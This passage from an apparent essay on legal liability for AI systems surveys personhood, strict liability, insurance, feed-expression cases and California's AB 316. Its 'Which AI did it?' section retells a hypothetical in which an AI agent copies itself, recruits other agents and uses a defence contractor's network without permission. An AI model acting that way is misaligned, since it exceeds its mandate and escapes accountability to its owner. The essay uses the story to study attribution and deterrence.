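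Legal personhood, by contrast, is a set of legal powers and duties, such as being able to own property and be sued, that a legislature can grant for purely practical reasons. A university can sign contracts because this helps it teach, and nobody has to believe it can suffer. List adds that making an AI system a legal person need not excuse its makers, just as incorporating a company does not excuse its directors.

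### Whether the licence would be fair

Da Silva's reply to List, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both ways of getting a licence. Nobody knows how to build a moral agent, so requiring one could keep very useful systems off the market. A program that diagnoses patients more accurately than doctors could save lives without understanding morality. Regulators could monitor its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

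Da Silva also thinks strict liability would create too much responsibility. The gap arises because nobody is fully responsible, so making one person pay for everything assigns that person more than their share. In a company, some members have agreed to take on legal responsibility and have real control. But a learning program may change after its programmers have lost contact with it, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. Da Silva argues that if the company that developed the program has to pay, this is ordinary corporate responsibility, and the comparison between companies and AI adds nothing.

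Making an individual programmer pay is more clearly unfair than making a company pay, since the company profits from the program and can include the cost of injuries in its price. Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable.

Suppose a program examines a million patients and injures 100 of them, at a cost of $200,000 each. Strict liability would cost its maker $20 per patient. A fund that charged every maker $20 per patient would compensate the injured just as well. But if the maker halved its injuries, it would save $10 per patient under strict liability and nothing under the fund, unless the fund adjusted its charges to each maker's record. Insurance can therefore replace the compensation that liability provides more easily than the incentive to prevent injuries.

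### Which AI did it?

Before anyone can be made to pay for harm, investigators have to find out which system caused it and who was behind that system. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, some of which bring in agents of their own. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

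Arbel and colleagues say the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects each action to a person or firm, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that courts can penalise the right one.

They think thin identity isn't enough because owners can't watch everything their agents do. If a shop worker attacks a customer, holding only the shop liable would do little to deter the worker, who knows about the plan and can most easily stop it. They argue that the same is true of a capable AI agent, which has a reason to obey the law if a fine would get in the way of its goal. This argument doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

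Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate that investigators could trace to the human owners. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had similar goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. The researchers expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent.

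Even if this prediction proved wrong, investigators could still use the certificate to find the owners. The deterrent is more speculative, since it works only on a system that understands the threat of a fine and has goals that need money. A fine would not deter the two-state planner, whose objective counts only minutes, so it would have to deter the people who choose that objective.

An A-corp might also be unable to pay. If it owned $10,000 and caused $1 million of damage that its owners could not reasonably have prevented, the victim might recover only 1% of the loss. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring insurance, as List proposes.

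### Whose expression a feed is

American courts have also had to decide whether the selection of content in a feed is the platform's own expression. The First Amendment limits the government's power to interfere with a company's expression. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects online services from many lawsuits over content that other people provide. A company may therefore want a court to treat its feed as its own expression when a state tries to regulate it, but as other people's content when a user sues.

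In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. It also said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression, as editing a newspaper's opinion page is. Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds apply the companies' written standards about what they don't want to promote. The Court did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression.

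In her concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that if people decide to remove certain posts and use an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. She thought that protection might not apply if an algorithm shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". She also questioned whether any person would have chosen what to express if a platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left it to determine which posts those were. Barrett did not settle either case, but her examples suggest that a company could lose some protection by leaving more of the judgment to software.

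Two months later, the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024) applied *Moody* to a lawsuit over a child's death. According to the complaint, TikTok's feed showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they are not content "provided by another", so Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims based on them. The ruling let these claims go ahead but did not decide whether TikTok was liable. The judges noted that Section 230 might have protected TikTok if Nylah had searched for the video.

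Critics doubt that the two laws fit together so neatly. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) points out that the *Moody* majority never used the phrase "first-party speech", and that arranging other people's posts may count as expression without making them the platform's own under Section 230. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) accepts the outcome but not the court's reasoning. The Third Circuit acknowledged that its ruling might depart from earlier decisions in other circuits.

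A feed like the two-state planner reflects no view about what anyone should see, so if other courts adopted *Anderson*'s reasoning, the feed's choices might not count as the company's expression. That would make them easier for a state to regulate, but, oddly, the company might also keep its Section 230 protection from lawsuits. The Third Circuit left open how the law treats such a feed.

The Ninth Circuit came closer to this question in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). A California law restricts "addictive feeds", which select items for children based on their online behaviour. The judges refused to block this restriction, partly because the trade group NetChoice could not challenge it on behalf of members whose algorithms all differed. MediaPost's *Court Upholds California Restrictions On Social Media Recommendations* quotes the court as saying that an algorithm that selects content from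 users' activity "probably is not expressive".

### "The AI did it"

In California, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 created this rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, but described a similar attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada refused to pay and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

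The California law bars a company from arguing that its system caused the harm by itself, but it leaves much of the responsibility gap open. An injured person still has to prove every part of her case, and the company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault. If a user sued over the planner, the company could not claim that the planner moved her into H by itself, but it could argue that no careful engineer would have expected this. That argument should weaken as researchers publish more about how recommenders can change people, because a careful company would then know what to test for.

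In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided a case about the design of social media without having to classify any software as a tool or an agent. A 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. According to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge let the verdict stand in June. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too.

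The verdict shows that jurors can hold a company responsible for careless design even if nobody at the company chose the particular videos a child saw. It was about how the companies designed their services, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from recommendations.

### The European approach

In 2017, a European Parliament report suggested exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. Critics suspected that manufacturers wanted to escape responsibility. The main European laws on platforms instead put duties on companies. The Digital Services Act covers what platforms promote, and the AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI.

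In *Beyond possessive agency*, Mbioh (2025) argues that these laws wrongly treat platforms as tools separate from their users. On this view, the feed partly shapes a user's intentions, so neither the user nor the platform fully owns the resulting choice. Mbioh goes too far in claiming that the gap between what recommenders predict and what people do is now negligible, since people ignore most of the posts they see. But the argument does weaken a company's defence that a user chose every video herself, if its feed helped to create her taste.

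### Whether the word "agent" lets makers off

Bryson fears that talk of machine agency hides the people responsible. Whether such talk also excuses them in law depends on the liability rule. The rule would matter, for example, if a company's AI agent caused harm that the company had taken reasonable care to prevent and could not have foreseen.

| Liability rule | Does the company pay? |
|---|---|
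| Negligence | No, because it took reasonable care |
| Strict liability | Yes |
| Vicarious liability, like an employer's for its staff | Yes, if the system acted unreasonably while serving the company's purposes |
| Liability for the AI system alone | No, so the victim depends on the system's assets or insurance |
| No-fault insurance | Only through what it pays into the fund |

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay even if the system were called an agent, while under the negligence rule, calling it a tool would not be enough to make the company pay. Under vicarious liability, comparing the system to an employee even gives a court a reason to make the company pay, which is the opposite of what Bryson worries about. A reviewer of List's paper suggested this approach and pointed out that it would not require the system to be a moral agent.

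Calling an AI system an "agent" could excuse a company if lawmakers made the system liable in the company's place. Lawmakers would have to choose that rule, because it wouldn't follow from a discovery that the system had goals. Courts have long allowed people to bring certain claims against a ship itself, although ships have no goals.
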